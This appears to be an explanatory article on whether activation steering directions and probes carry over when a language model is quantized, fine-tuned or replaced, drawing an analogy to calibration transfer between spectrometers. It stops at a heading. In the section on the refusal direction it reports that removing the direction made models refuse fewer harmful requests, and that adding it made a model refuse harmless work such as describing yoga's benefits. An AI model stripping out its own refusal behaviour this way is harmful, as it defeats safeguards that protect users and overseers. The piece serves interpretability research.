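# Transferring steering directions between versions, fine-tunes and quantized copies of a language model

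## What is a steering direction, and why might it stop working when the model changes?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. A steering direction is a fixed vector that researchers can add to these activations while the model runs to change its behavior without retraining it. An activation's position along the vector also indicates how strongly some property, such as the harmfulness of a request, is present in the text. Researchers have found usable directions for refusal, sentiment, sycophancy and truthfulness, among others.

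Every steering direction comes from one model, called the source model. Developers regularly compress models to save memory, train them further or replace them. Anyone who relies on a direction then needs to know whether it still works on the changed model, called the target model, and how to repair it if it does not. Chemists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a calibration built on one spectrometer often gives wrong readings on another.

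### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two corrections, one from an attention step that draws on earlier tokens and one from a small feed-forward network (the MLP) that works on the token alone, and adds both to the vector:

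new x = x + attention + MLP

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A fifty-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 activation vectors, one for each layer at each token position.

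A steering direction comes from one layer and usually one token position, and it may not work at others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes in its review of earlier measurements that the coordinates of the residual stream shift with depth. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a vector loses much of its effect far from the layer that produced it.

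### From two averages to a direction

The usual way to compute a steering direction is the difference of means. Researchers run prompts that show a property and prompts that lack it through the model, record each prompt's activation at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Three harmless requests give the activations (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), whose mean is (1, 1). Three harmful requests give (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 3), whose mean is (5, 4). The direction is

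r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the unit vector, which points the same way with length 1, is r̂ = (0.8, 0.6).

Steering by activation addition replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + α r

where α is the steering strength. At α = 1 the harmless activation (1, 2) moves to (5, 5), exactly where one of the harmful requests lay. At α = 0.5 it moves to (3, 3.5), between the two groups, and a negative α pushes the other way.

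Monitoring leaves the activation alone and takes its dot product with the unit vector:

score = r̂ · x = 0.8 x₁ + 0.6 x₂

The harmless requests score 0.6, 2.0 and 1.6, and the harmful ones score 5.6, 7.0 and 6.6. A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two average scores, sorts all six correctly. A direction with such a threshold is a probe, a linear classifier that reads a property without changing anything. Projection removes an activation's component along the direction, which tests how far a behaviour depends on that direction.

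Studies of transfer lean on a few standard measures:

- Cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), compares the angles of two vectors: 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.
- Class separation, d′, is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the square root of their average variance.
- AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

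The six invented requests have a d′ of about 8.5 and an AUROC of 1, but in real data the two classes can overlap heavily along the direction, as they do in several of Braun's datasets.

### The refusal direction

The best-known steering direction is the refusal direction, which points from a model's mean activation on harmless requests to its mean activation on harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracted it from 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 instructions of each kind and computed the difference in means at every layer, for each chat-template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. For each model, they kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts with little change to other behaviour.

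Adding that vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B IT, a small Google model, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Projecting the direction out made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each of the 13 models. Refusal has since become a convenient test case for transfer because the effect is large and refusals are easy to count.

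### How a model can change

Training sets a model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one activation into the next. Quantization stores those weights with fewer bits, fine-tuning trains them further, and a new pretraining run produces new ones from scratch.

| Change | What it does | Coordinates of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 quantization | Rounds each weight to one of 256 levels, with a scale factor for each group of weights | Kept |
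| NF4 quantization | Rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which lie closest together near zero, where most weights fall | Kept, with more rounding error |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction, W + BA, in which B and A are thin matrices | Inherited, may drift |
| Full fine-tuning | Updates all the weights on new data | Inherited, may drift |
| Instruction tuning | Fine-tunes a base model on instructions paired with good answers | Inherited, may drift |
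| Distillation | Trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs | Those of the student's starting weights |
| New pretraining run | Trains from fresh random weights | New |
| Different width | Changes how many numbers the residual stream has | No one-to-one match |

### Why descent matters

A model's coordinates are largely an accident of its training. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms for large models, explains why. Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model computing exactly the same function because the rotations cancel.

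In the two-dimensional example, rotating every activation by 90 degrees moves (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). The class means become (−1, 1) and (−4, 5). Their difference is now (−3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the old direction, (4, 3). The rotated model answers every prompt as before, but the old direction gives the harmful requests the same three scores as the harmless ones.

Two training runs that start from different random weights need not arrive at the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters. The best-fitting rotation between one version's activations and another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. McCann also took vectors for sentiment, name bias and the size of numbers from one version and added them unchanged to others, where they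 disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in their own model. This disturbance was measured as a distance between output distributions, which gives the size of a change but not its direction. The experiment therefore shows that unchanged vectors have a different effect in another version, but not that they produce the opposite behaviour. Nobody had yet repeated the work on models above 10 billion parameters.

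Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do carry special significance in trained transformers, so they are not wholly arbitrary in practice. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. This does little to help someone reuse an old direction, because nothing makes two separate training runs put the same content on the same coordinate. McCann's rotations were no closer to a simple reshuffling of coordinates than random rotations would be.

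A frozen direction, meaning one applied unchanged, therefore has a fair chance of working when the target's weights descend from the source's, and almost none after a new pretraining run. In that case, someone has to refit the direction on the target's own activations or translate it with a map, a function fitted on texts that both models have processed. A distilled student inherits the source model's coordinates only if it began as a copy of the source. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when one learned from the other's outputs.

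Even when one model is trained from another, their internal coordinates can differ considerably. McCann followed one Pythia model from step 3,000 of its training to step 143,000 and found a rotation about half as large as the one between separate training runs. That interval covers 98% of the model's training, though, which is far more than most fine-tuning.

You cannot tell from version numbers whether a new model was built from an older one's weights. DeepSeek built V3.1 on the original V3 base checkpoint. GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 but uses a newly trained base model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. Even a model built from another's weights can have a different width. Meta initialized Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, but the residual stream has 3,072 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger, so a steering vector from one cannot be added to the residual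 stream of the other. When the weights are public, anyone can test for descent directly. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, even though one descendant had trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

### What can go wrong

Even when the coordinates survive, a frozen direction can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

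The direction for a behaviour can rotate when the model changes. If the changed model's direction lies at an angle θ to the old one, only a fraction cos θ of the old vector's length lies along it, which is 87% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60. The rest of the vector pushes the activations in a different direction. Quantization appears to rotate directions only slightly. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.945 or more after NF4 quantization. Differences that small may partly reflect sampling, because a direction estimated from a limited set of prompts varies with the prompts used. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, it took up to 150 prompt pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs, all on one unchanged model. A low cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the old vector will fail. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from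 seven kinds of prompt, and they steered about equally well even though they pointed in distinct directions.

The useful strength can change even when the direction does not. If further training doubled every activation in the example, the class means would be 10 apart instead of 5. The old vector at α = 1 would then move a harmless activation only halfway to the other class mean, even though the cosine similarity between the old and new directions would still be 1.

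The correct threshold for a probe can shift when the model changes. Suppose the target model adds (2, 2) to every activation. Every score rises by 2.8, so the harmless requests now score 3.4, 4.8 and 4.4. Two of the three exceed the old threshold of 3.9 and cause false alarms, although d′ and AUROC have not changed. Raising the threshold by the same 2.8, to 6.7, restores the original classifications.

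The best layer or token position for steering can change when the model does. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, searched all layers and settled on layer 13 for Llama 2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5-14B-Chat. The refusal direction comes from tokens of the chat template, so even within one model family, a successor with a new template may have a different token at the old position. In DeepSeek's V3.1, changing the template also switches the model between its thinking and non-thinking modes.

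Finally, the model's unsteered behaviour can change, so the steered target differs from the steered source even though the vector has the same effect as before. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), NF4 quantization raised the mean toxicity of unsteered text by 12% on IBM's Granite and by 8% on Google's Gemma, though the Gemma result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The quantized models also repeated themselves slightly more, which may explain part of the rise. Only running the target model without steering can distinguish such a change from a fault in the direction.

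### Steering is uneven within a single model

A frozen direction is unlikely to work better in the target model than it did in the source model, where its effect is often inconsistent. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona and attitudes. For each input, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as the steering strength increased. The effect varied widely between inputs on every dataset, and on several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, which an average over inputs would hide. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was labeled A or B, even though the training prompts balanced the labels.

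Much of the variation in how well steering works comes from the concept and its dataset. Datasets that produced effective steering directions in Llama 2-7B-Chat also tended to do so in Qwen 1.5-14B-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. So if steering works poorly for a concept in the source model, it will probably work poorly in the target too, and refitting the direction may not help.

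There are ways to spot such concepts in advance. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found steering more reliable where the two classes had a high d′ along the direction and where the differences between individual prompt pairs pointed the same way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the class means by the spread within the classes, and this ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction. The evidence is correlational, and because it comes from multiple-choice answers, it is weaker for free-running text. Still, class separation is easy to check on the source model before any transfer. If the classes barely separate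 there, a weak effect in the target does not show that the transfer failed.

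## How do chemists carry a calibration from one spectrometer to another?

A near-infrared spectrometer shines light on a sample and records how much the sample absorbs at each of several hundred wavelengths. Chemical bonds absorb at characteristic wavelengths, so a laboratory can estimate the moisture, fat or protein in a food from its spectrum within seconds, without a slow chemical analysis. The formula that turns a spectrum into an estimate is called a calibration and, like a probe on a language model, is a weighted sum of many measurements. Chemists use a set of techniques called calibration transfer to make a calibration from one instrument valid on another.

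### From a spectrum to a concentration

Write the spectrum as a row of numbers x, with one number for each wavelength channel. The calibration consists of a column of weights b, the regression vector, and a constant b₀:

ŷ = xb + b₀

where ŷ is the predicted concentration. To find b, chemists measure the spectra of many samples, analyze the same samples in the laboratory to get reference values, and fit the weights that best reproduce those values. Neighboring channels rise and fall together, which makes ordinary least squares unstable. Most chemists therefore use partial least squares, which condenses the spectrum into a few combinations of channels that vary with the concentration (latent variables) and fits the regression on those. The result is still one weight per channel. Mishra, Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues (2021), in *Are standard sample measurements still needed to transfer multivariate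 calibration models*, give the example of fat in meat, where the calibration relies most on the bands around 1,200 nanometers, a region in which carbon–hydrogen bonds absorb.

The standard measure of accuracy is the root mean square error of prediction. It is the square root of the average squared error on test samples not used in the fit, and it has the same units as the concentration.

Building a good calibration for soil typically takes hundreds of samples and weeks or months of measurement, according to *soil spectroscopy research* (2024) from NRCS, the US government's soil conservation agency. Those figures are for the mid-infrared, a band of longer wavelengths where the same methods apply. Repeating this work for every new instrument would lose most of spectroscopy's advantage over chemical analysis.

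### Why a second instrument gives wrong readings

Even two spectrometers of the same model rarely give the same spectrum for the same sample. If one wavelength scale is off by a fraction of a nanometer, every weight in b multiplies a slightly wrong part of an absorption band. Coarser resolution broadens and flattens the peaks, and detectors differ in sensitivity and noise. An ageing lamp can also shift the whole absorbance scale, according to *Universal Calibration* (2025), a tutorial in the trade magazine Spectroscopy. A single instrument can therefore drift away from its own calibration.

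Mishra and colleagues note that temperature also affects a spectrum, shifting the baseline and moving the oxygen–hydrogen peaks, especially in moist products. The hardest cases combine several changes, as when a laboratory applies a calibration for whole rice kernels to rice flour on another instrument at another temperature.

A made-up calibration with two channels shows the effect. Its coefficients are b = (20, −5) and its intercept is b₀ = 0, so it predicts moisture as 20x₁ − 5x₂. The second instrument has coarser resolution, so its first channel records 80% of the true first channel plus 20% of the second.

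| Sample | Spectrum on the primary instrument | Spectrum on the secondary instrument | True moisture (%) | Old calibration on the secondary instrument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.5) | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| B | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.60, 1.0) | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.76, 0.6) | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| D | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.60, 0.2) | 13.0 | 11.0 |

The primary instrument is the one the chemist used to build the calibration. Although the spectra differ by at most 0.1, the predictions are wrong by up to two percentage points, too low for some samples and too high for another.

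### Correcting the predictions

The simplest remedy, slope and bias correction, leaves the spectra alone and adjusts the final number. Someone measures a few samples of known concentration on the secondary instrument and fits a straight line between the true values y and the predictions p. If samples with true values of 10, 12 and 14 give predictions of 10.8, 13.0 and 15.2, the line is

p = 1.1y − 0.2

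Solving for y gives y = (p + 0.2) / 1.1, so a later reading of 14.1 becomes 13.0.

Parrott, McIntyre and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration model transfer in mid-infrared process analysis*, write that this tends to work when the instruments differ in a simple way that is the same for all samples. It fails for samples C and D, which both contain 13% moisture but read 12.2 and 11.0 on the secondary instrument, because no single line can bring both readings back to 13.

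A slightly more flexible method corrects each wavelength separately. Serva, Calore and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*, tested two such corrections on butter. Spectral bias correction adds the average difference between the instruments at each wavelength. Shenk–Westerhaus standardization fits both a slope and an offset at each wavelength. Neither can undo a blend of neighboring channels like the one in the example, because both correct each channel without using data from the others.

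### Direct standardization

Direct standardization corrects the whole spectrum at once. It needs transfer standards, which are physical samples that someone measures on both instruments, but it does not need their concentrations. The procedure has three steps:

1. Stack the standards' spectra from the primary instrument as the rows of a matrix P, and their spectra from the secondary instrument as the rows of S, in the same order.
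2. Find the matrix F that brings SF as close as possible to P. The least-squares answer is F = S⁺P, where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix.
3. Multiply each new secondary spectrum x by F and apply the old calibration: ŷ = xFb + b₀.

With samples A and B as the standards, F has the rows (1.25, 0) and (−0.25, 1). Multiplying C's secondary spectrum, (0.76, 0.6), by F gives (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly C's primary spectrum, so the old calibration gives the correct 13%.

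Multiplying F by b first gives the same result as multiplying x by F first, so xFb is x times the vector Fb. In the example, Fb = (25, −10). Applying these weights directly to the uncorrected secondary spectra gives 13% for both C and D. Fb is itself a regression vector, so a chemist can compute it once, store it in the secondary instrument and use it without transforming any more spectra.

Backward standardization applies the correction in the other direction. It makes the old calibration spectra look as if they came from the secondary instrument, and the chemist then fits a new calibration to them. This takes more work, but the chemist can also include real spectra from the secondary instrument in the fit.

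When the standards are few, direct standardization deletes any feature of a new sample that none of the standards share. A widely used set of corn spectra has 700 channels, so F has 490,000 entries. Ten standards cannot determine that many numbers, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest matrix that fits. Since xF = (xS⁺)P, every corrected spectrum is then a weighted sum of the standards' primary spectra.

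Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020), in *Graph-Based Calibration Transfer*, demonstrated this on the corn data, which consist of 80 samples measured on three instruments. Corn spoils, so they used three pieces of standard glass as transfer standards. Direct standardization introduced features of the glass into the corn spectra and made them useless for calibration. Their method leaves the spectra unchanged. While fitting the calibration, it penalizes any latent variable on which the two instruments' readings of the same piece of glass differ. For moisture, the error on the second instrument was 0.61 without transfer and 0.21 with this method, compared with 0.20 on the original instrument. The method worked with one or two latent variables, but with a third, making the glass readings agree no longer made the corn readings agree.

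### Piecewise direct standardization

Optical differences mostly mix wavelengths that lie close together. A channel at 1,200 nanometers on one instrument may correspond to a blend of channels from 1,196 to 1,204 on another, but hardly ever to one at 2,000. Piecewise direct standardization uses this fact to reduce the number of unknowns. It predicts each primary channel from a small window of secondary channels around the same wavelength:

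primary channel j ≈ f₁ · secondary channel (j − 2) + … + f₅ · secondary channel (j + 2)

The five coefficients go into column j of F, and the rest of the column is zero. Repeating the regression for every channel makes F banded, with nonzero entries only near the diagonal. For the corn data, a window of five leaves about 3,500 coefficients instead of 490,000. Each regression has only five unknowns, so a handful of standards can be enough.

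The chemist must also choose the width of the window. A window that is too narrow misses part of the shift, and one that is too wide brings back the problem of too many unknowns. Parrott and colleagues had to set aside at least one additional standard to choose the width. They also warn that choosing the number of components in the local regressions poorly can leave artifacts in the corrected spectrum.

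### Spectral space transformation

Spectral space transformation describes the difference between instruments with a few patterns that span the whole spectrum. It places each standard's two spectra side by side in one long row and runs a principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation between rows. Every pattern has a primary half and a secondary half. Stack the primary halves as the rows of a matrix A and the secondary halves as the rows of B. The correction for a new secondary spectrum x is

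t = xB⁺
x′ = x + t(A − B)

The vector t contains the amount of each secondary pattern in the new spectrum, and the second line replaces those patterns with their primary counterparts. Anything in x that the patterns do not cover stays unchanged, whereas direct standardization would remove it. The only setting is the number of patterns. Parrott and colleagues recommend using as many patterns as standards when there are fewer than seven standards.

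Several related methods compress the spectra from each instrument separately and fit the correction between the compressed versions. Some of them use canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of channels that correlate best across two instruments. According to Mishra and colleagues, these methods can connect instruments with different numbers of channels. Spectroscopy's *Calibration Transfer Chemometrics, Part I* (2017) says that many transfer methods are also based on Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and stretches one set of points to fit another as closely as possible.

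### Projecting out the differences

External parameter orthogonalization makes no attempt to reproduce the primary spectrum. It finds the directions in which the instruments disagree and removes them from every spectrum. The chemist subtracts each standard's primary spectrum from its secondary spectrum, runs a principal component analysis on the differences, and puts the leading directions into the columns of a matrix V. Each spectrum then becomes

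x* = x − xVVᵀ

The chemist applies this projection to the old calibration spectra, fits a new b to the projected spectra, and applies the same projection to every spectrum measured later, so that one calibration works for both instruments.

The projection can remove chemical information along with the differences between instruments. In the two-channel example, the instruments differ by (−0.1, 0) for sample A and (0.1, 0) for sample B. All the disagreement is in the first channel, so the projection deletes that channel and leaves only the second. Samples C and D have the same moisture but second-channel readings of 0.6 and 0.2, so the second channel alone cannot measure moisture. Losing two or three directions out of 700 usually does much less harm, unless the substance of interest absorbs along them.

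Dynamic orthogonal projection is a variant that needs no paired measurements. According to Mishra and colleagues, it uses a few samples of known composition, measured on the secondary instrument, and constructs virtual counterparts for them from the primary instrument's data. This helps when the instruments are far apart or the original one has broken.

### Adding new samples to the calibration

Chemists can also change the calibration data by spiking, which means adding a few samples measured on the secondary instrument, with their reference values, to the original set and fitting the calibration again. A few new samples have little influence on a large library, so chemists often give them extra weight. If 10 samples join 1,000, they make up about 1% of the data, but counting each of them 20 times raises their share to a sixth.

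Spiking requires laboratory analysis of every added sample, which direct standardization avoids, but spiking can correct for more than the change of instrument. If the new samples also come from a different region or production line, their reference values help the calibration account for that difference too.

A global calibration does the same thing in advance by pooling samples from several instruments, temperatures and sites before the first fit. The regression then tends to favor wavelengths that are reliable across all of them. According to Parrott and colleagues, the drawbacks are that global calibrations need many samples and that nobody can anticipate every future source of variation.

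Newer methods use spectra from the secondary instrument without reference values. Domain-invariant partial least squares, for instance, looks for latent variables that predict the concentration and have a similar distribution on both instruments. Mishra and colleagues stress that this works only if the relation between spectrum and concentration is the same on both instruments and the two sets of samples cover similar concentrations. If the samples on the second instrument are wetter than those on the first, the method can treat the extra moisture as an instrument fault and remove it.

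*Calibration transfer between different spectrometers by wavelength correspondence* (Tengstrand, Solberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to avoid transfer standards. The method matches corresponding wavelengths on the two instruments, builds a calibration for the new instrument, and then applies a slope and bias correction. It still requires a few samples with reference values for tuning.

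### Choosing the transfer standards

Most corrections are reliable only for spectra that resemble the standards, so the choice of standards can matter as much as the choice of method. Chemists often use the Kennard–Stone algorithm to select standards whose spectra are spread out. It starts with the two samples whose spectra are farthest apart, then repeatedly adds the sample that is farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbor.

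If five samples lie at 0, 1, 5, 7 and 10 on a single scale, the algorithm starts with 0 and 10. It next picks 5, which is five units from the nearest chosen sample, while 7 is three units away and 1 is only one. It then picks 7, which is now two units from the nearest chosen sample, while 1 is still one unit away. The procedure covers the range well, but it also picks outliers early, because faulty measurements tend to lie far from everything else.

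Parrott and colleagues measured how much the choice of standards matters. They prepared 16 mixtures of acetone, ethanol and ethyl acetate, used 10 for calibration and 6 for testing, and tried six sets of four standards. Every set improved the predictions, but in general only the set that spanned the full range of compositions restored the accuracy of the original instrument. When the instruments differed strongly, direct standardization and spectral space transformation both got worse with standards from a limited part of the range. Piecewise standardization was less affected, but it could also fail if the sample used to choose the window lay in the middle of that limited range.

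Chemists can transfer a calibration with a small number of standards. When the forage and feed industry began to transfer calibrations from one master instrument in the 1980s, it used 60 sealed samples, and a test on six instruments indicated that 10 were enough. In that test, described in Spectroscopy's 2017 review, the instruments disagreed with one another less than laboratories did when they analyzed the same materials chemically. Some recent methods need far more samples. Parrott and colleagues found published examples that need half as many new samples as the original calibration set, or even the same number.

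### How the methods compare

The experiment with the solvent mixtures also shows when transfer is worth the effort. Parrott and colleagues measured the mixtures with several combinations of spectrometer and immersion probe. The table shows the prediction errors for acetone, in percent by weight, with four standards that span the full range.

| Change | Original setup | No transfer | Direct standardization | Piecewise | Spectral space transformation |
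|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different spectrometer, same probe | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7–2.3 | 2.3 |
| Different probe, same diameter | 1.0 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.4 |
| Wider probe | 3.7 | 78.4 | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 | 5.2 |

Switching to a new spectrometer barely affected the acetone calibration, and correcting for the change brought no clear benefit. A wider probe absorbed much more light and made the old calibration useless, but correcting it with four standards made it usable again. Spectral space transformation was less accurate at first because the two sets of spectra differed so much in magnitude. When Parrott and colleagues rescaled the secondary spectra to the same overall magnitude, its error also fell to 3.0. With only six test mixtures, differences of a few tenths between methods mean little.

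Calibration transfer can also make predictions worse. *Effective Calibration Transfer via Möbius and Affine Transformations* (Kneale and Booksh, 2018) compared transfer methods on pharmaceutical tablets measured on two instruments, with 460 tablets in the test set. Without correction, predictions of the tablets' assay value from the second instrument's spectra had an error of 8.0. Direct standardization reduced the error to 6.0, but piecewise standardization raised it to 15.1. In 12 such comparisons, piecewise standardization did worse than no correction five times, and direct standardization did so twice. Kneale and Booksh used no preprocessing and an unusually wide window of 300 channels, so their results are probably a poor guide to what careful tuning can achieve.

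*Improved Principal Component Analysis (IPCA)* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results for the piecewise method, using a window of 17 channels. On the first dataset, the piecewise method reduced the error in one direction from 14.4 to 3.6 milligrams, close to the 3.4 of a calibration made on the instrument itself. The paper's own method, which uses principal components, reached 4.2. In the opposite direction, the paper's method had a slightly lower error than the piecewise method, 3.4 against 3.5. It also had a lower error between a miniature spectrometer and a laboratory one, 2.1 against 2.8 milligrams per milliliter, but the piecewise method did better in most of the comparisons on the remaining dataset.

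Two studies of soil reached nearly opposite conclusions about standardization. Sanderman, Gholizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of a large mid-infrared soil spectral library between two FTIR spectrometers*, applied calibrations from a large US government library to spectra from a second instrument. They reported accuracy as the ratio of the natural spread in a soil property to the prediction error, so higher is better. With careful preprocessing but no transfer, the ratio was already 4.9 for total carbon, 2.0 for pH and 3.6 for clay. Spectral space transformation consistently beat both direct and piecewise standardization, and about 50 transfer samples worked best. The transformation raised the ratio to 7.7 for carbon, cutting the error by about a third, and to 2.2 for pH. Most of the gain came from removing a constant bias. No method improved the predictions for clay.

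*Application Of Calibration Transfer Techniques Between Different Mid-Infrared Spectrometers/Modules* (Gamagedara, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 2,564 samples from the same government library, 1,521 regional samples and four spectrometers or modules. External parameter orthogonalization and spiking made the predictions consistent across instruments, while slope and bias correction, direct standardization and piecewise standardization had limited success. Combining spiking with two preprocessing steps that remove baseline shifts and differences in scale gave the best results. When the library was used for training and the regional soils for testing, this combination raised R², the share of a property's variation that the predictions explain, by 0.35 on average.

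The different soils may explain part of the disagreement. Spiking adds reference values, so it can adapt a national library to local soils as well as to a new instrument, whereas standardization can correct only for the instrument. The two studies also used different numbers of instruments and tested different sets of methods, so they don't show which method is better in general.

Serva and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing five methods on the same samples. They measured 99 butters on a benchtop spectrometer and three handheld ones (the Aurora, JDSU and ISC) and predicted 32 properties, from moisture to individual fatty acids. They used Kennard–Stone selection to divide the butters into 20 transfer standards, 50 calibration samples, 10 samples for updating the calibration on each handheld instrument and 19 test samples. The best method varied with the instrument and the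 property. On the Aurora, each of the five methods was best for at least one property, while on the ISC, piecewise standardization was most often the best. After transfer, the average R² was 0.62 on the Aurora, 0.57 on the JDSU and 0.35 on the ISC.

Similar spectra did not guarantee a better transfer. The JDSU's raw spectra had a correlation of 0.98 with the benchtop instrument's, compared with 0.94 for the Aurora, but the Aurora gave the most accurate predictions for 18 of the 32 properties and the JDSU for 12. For 30 properties, the best transferred calibration had a smaller error than the benchtop instrument. That result is probably too optimistic, because Serva and colleagues tried many combinations of preprocessing and transfer method and chose the best ones using the same 19 butters on which they reported the errors.

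No method works best in every case. Sanderman and colleagues advise laboratories to scan a small set of representative samples on both instruments before deciding whether they need a correction. The tablet results are a good reason to include the uncorrected calibration in that comparison.

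## Which parts of the spectrometer comparison hold for language models?

A spectrometer turns a sample into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with a text. In both fields, people learn a set of weights from one spectrometer or model and want to use it on another, so most of the vocabulary translates directly.

| Spectroscopy | Language models |
|---|---|
| Sample | Text |
| Spectrometer | Model, read at one layer and token position |
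| Spectrum | Activation |
| Wavelength channel | Coordinate of the residual stream |
| Regression vector and constant | Probe and threshold |
| Laboratory reference value | Label |
| Transfer standards | Anchor prompts |
| Correction matrix | Map |
| No counterpart | Steering direction |

Some of the mathematics is the same too. Direct standardization finds the matrix that best turns one instrument's readings of the standards into the other's. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted matrices between the activations of smaller and larger models in much the same way, minimizing the squared error on texts that both models had processed.

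Nobody appears to have explicitly applied chemometric calibration transfer to language-model activations, so the comparison is an argument by analogy. The algebra applies wherever its assumptions hold. But the chemists' practical findings, such as the test in which 10 samples were enough to match six instruments, come from spectra and would need testing on language models.

### Anchor prompts are cheap and do not decay

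Physical standards need careful handling. Serva and colleagues stored their butters at −20 °C, kept them at 4 °C during scanning to limit heating by the lamp, and varied the order in which they used the instruments. If a sample decays between two measurements, the correction includes the decay. Stored text doesn't change, and an unchanged model gives the same activations for it every time, apart from small rounding differences.

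Anchor prompts are also plentiful. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 neutral texts taken from Wikipedia sentences. In the corn example, ten standards were too few to determine a correction for 700 channels. Here, fitting each coordinate of the target involves a few thousand unknowns, fewer than the number of texts.

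Both models must process the same input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an experiment that omits the chat template and the start token, so a base model and its successors receive identical token sequences. Models from different families may split the same text into different tokens, in which case their activations can't be matched token by token. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared activations at the last token of each text, when both models have processed the whole text.

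The anchors should also resemble the texts people will use the direction on. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13–47% on texts about truthfulness or sentiment. Chemists had a similar problem when they used glass to correct spectra of corn. The problem is easier to fix with language models, because adding more suitable texts takes little effort.

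### Neighboring coordinates are unrelated

Piecewise direct standardization relies on the order of the wavelengths because it rebuilds each channel from a window of nearby channels. *Standardization of Second-Order Instruments* (Wang and Kowalski, 1993) extended the method to instruments that record absorbance over both wavelength and time, using one banded matrix for each axis. Windows suit both axes because nearby wavelengths are related, and so are nearby times.

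The coordinates of a residual stream have no such order. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, studied models that use RMSNorm, a common step that rescales each activation by its overall magnitude. These models still compute the same function if you shuffle the coordinates, flip the sign of any of them and adjust the weights to match. When Sweeney did this to Llama-2-7B-chat, its raw output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Coordinate 17 in one model can therefore correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another, and coordinates 16 and 18 are no special help in reconstructing coordinate 17. Anthropic found that individual coordinates have special significance in trained models, but this does not relate a coordinate to its neighbors.

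What can replace the window depends on whether one model was trained from the other. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of several base models with those of models trained further from them, 96.2–100% of coordinates matched the one with the same number. For these further-trained models, the natural counterpart is a window one channel wide, meaning a slope and an offset for each coordinate, as in Shenk–Westerhaus standardization.

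No window of neighboring coordinates works for models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that only 15 of 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner across four sets of texts. Reordering one model's coordinates to predict the other's activations gave an R² of −0.74, worse than always predicting the average. A full matrix fitted with ridge regression reached 0.47. Ridge regression penalizes large matrix entries, which limits overfitting without assuming that neighbors are related. Serva and colleagues used it to stabilize direct standardization, and Sadeghi and Becker used it for their maps.

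### Steering writes as well as reads

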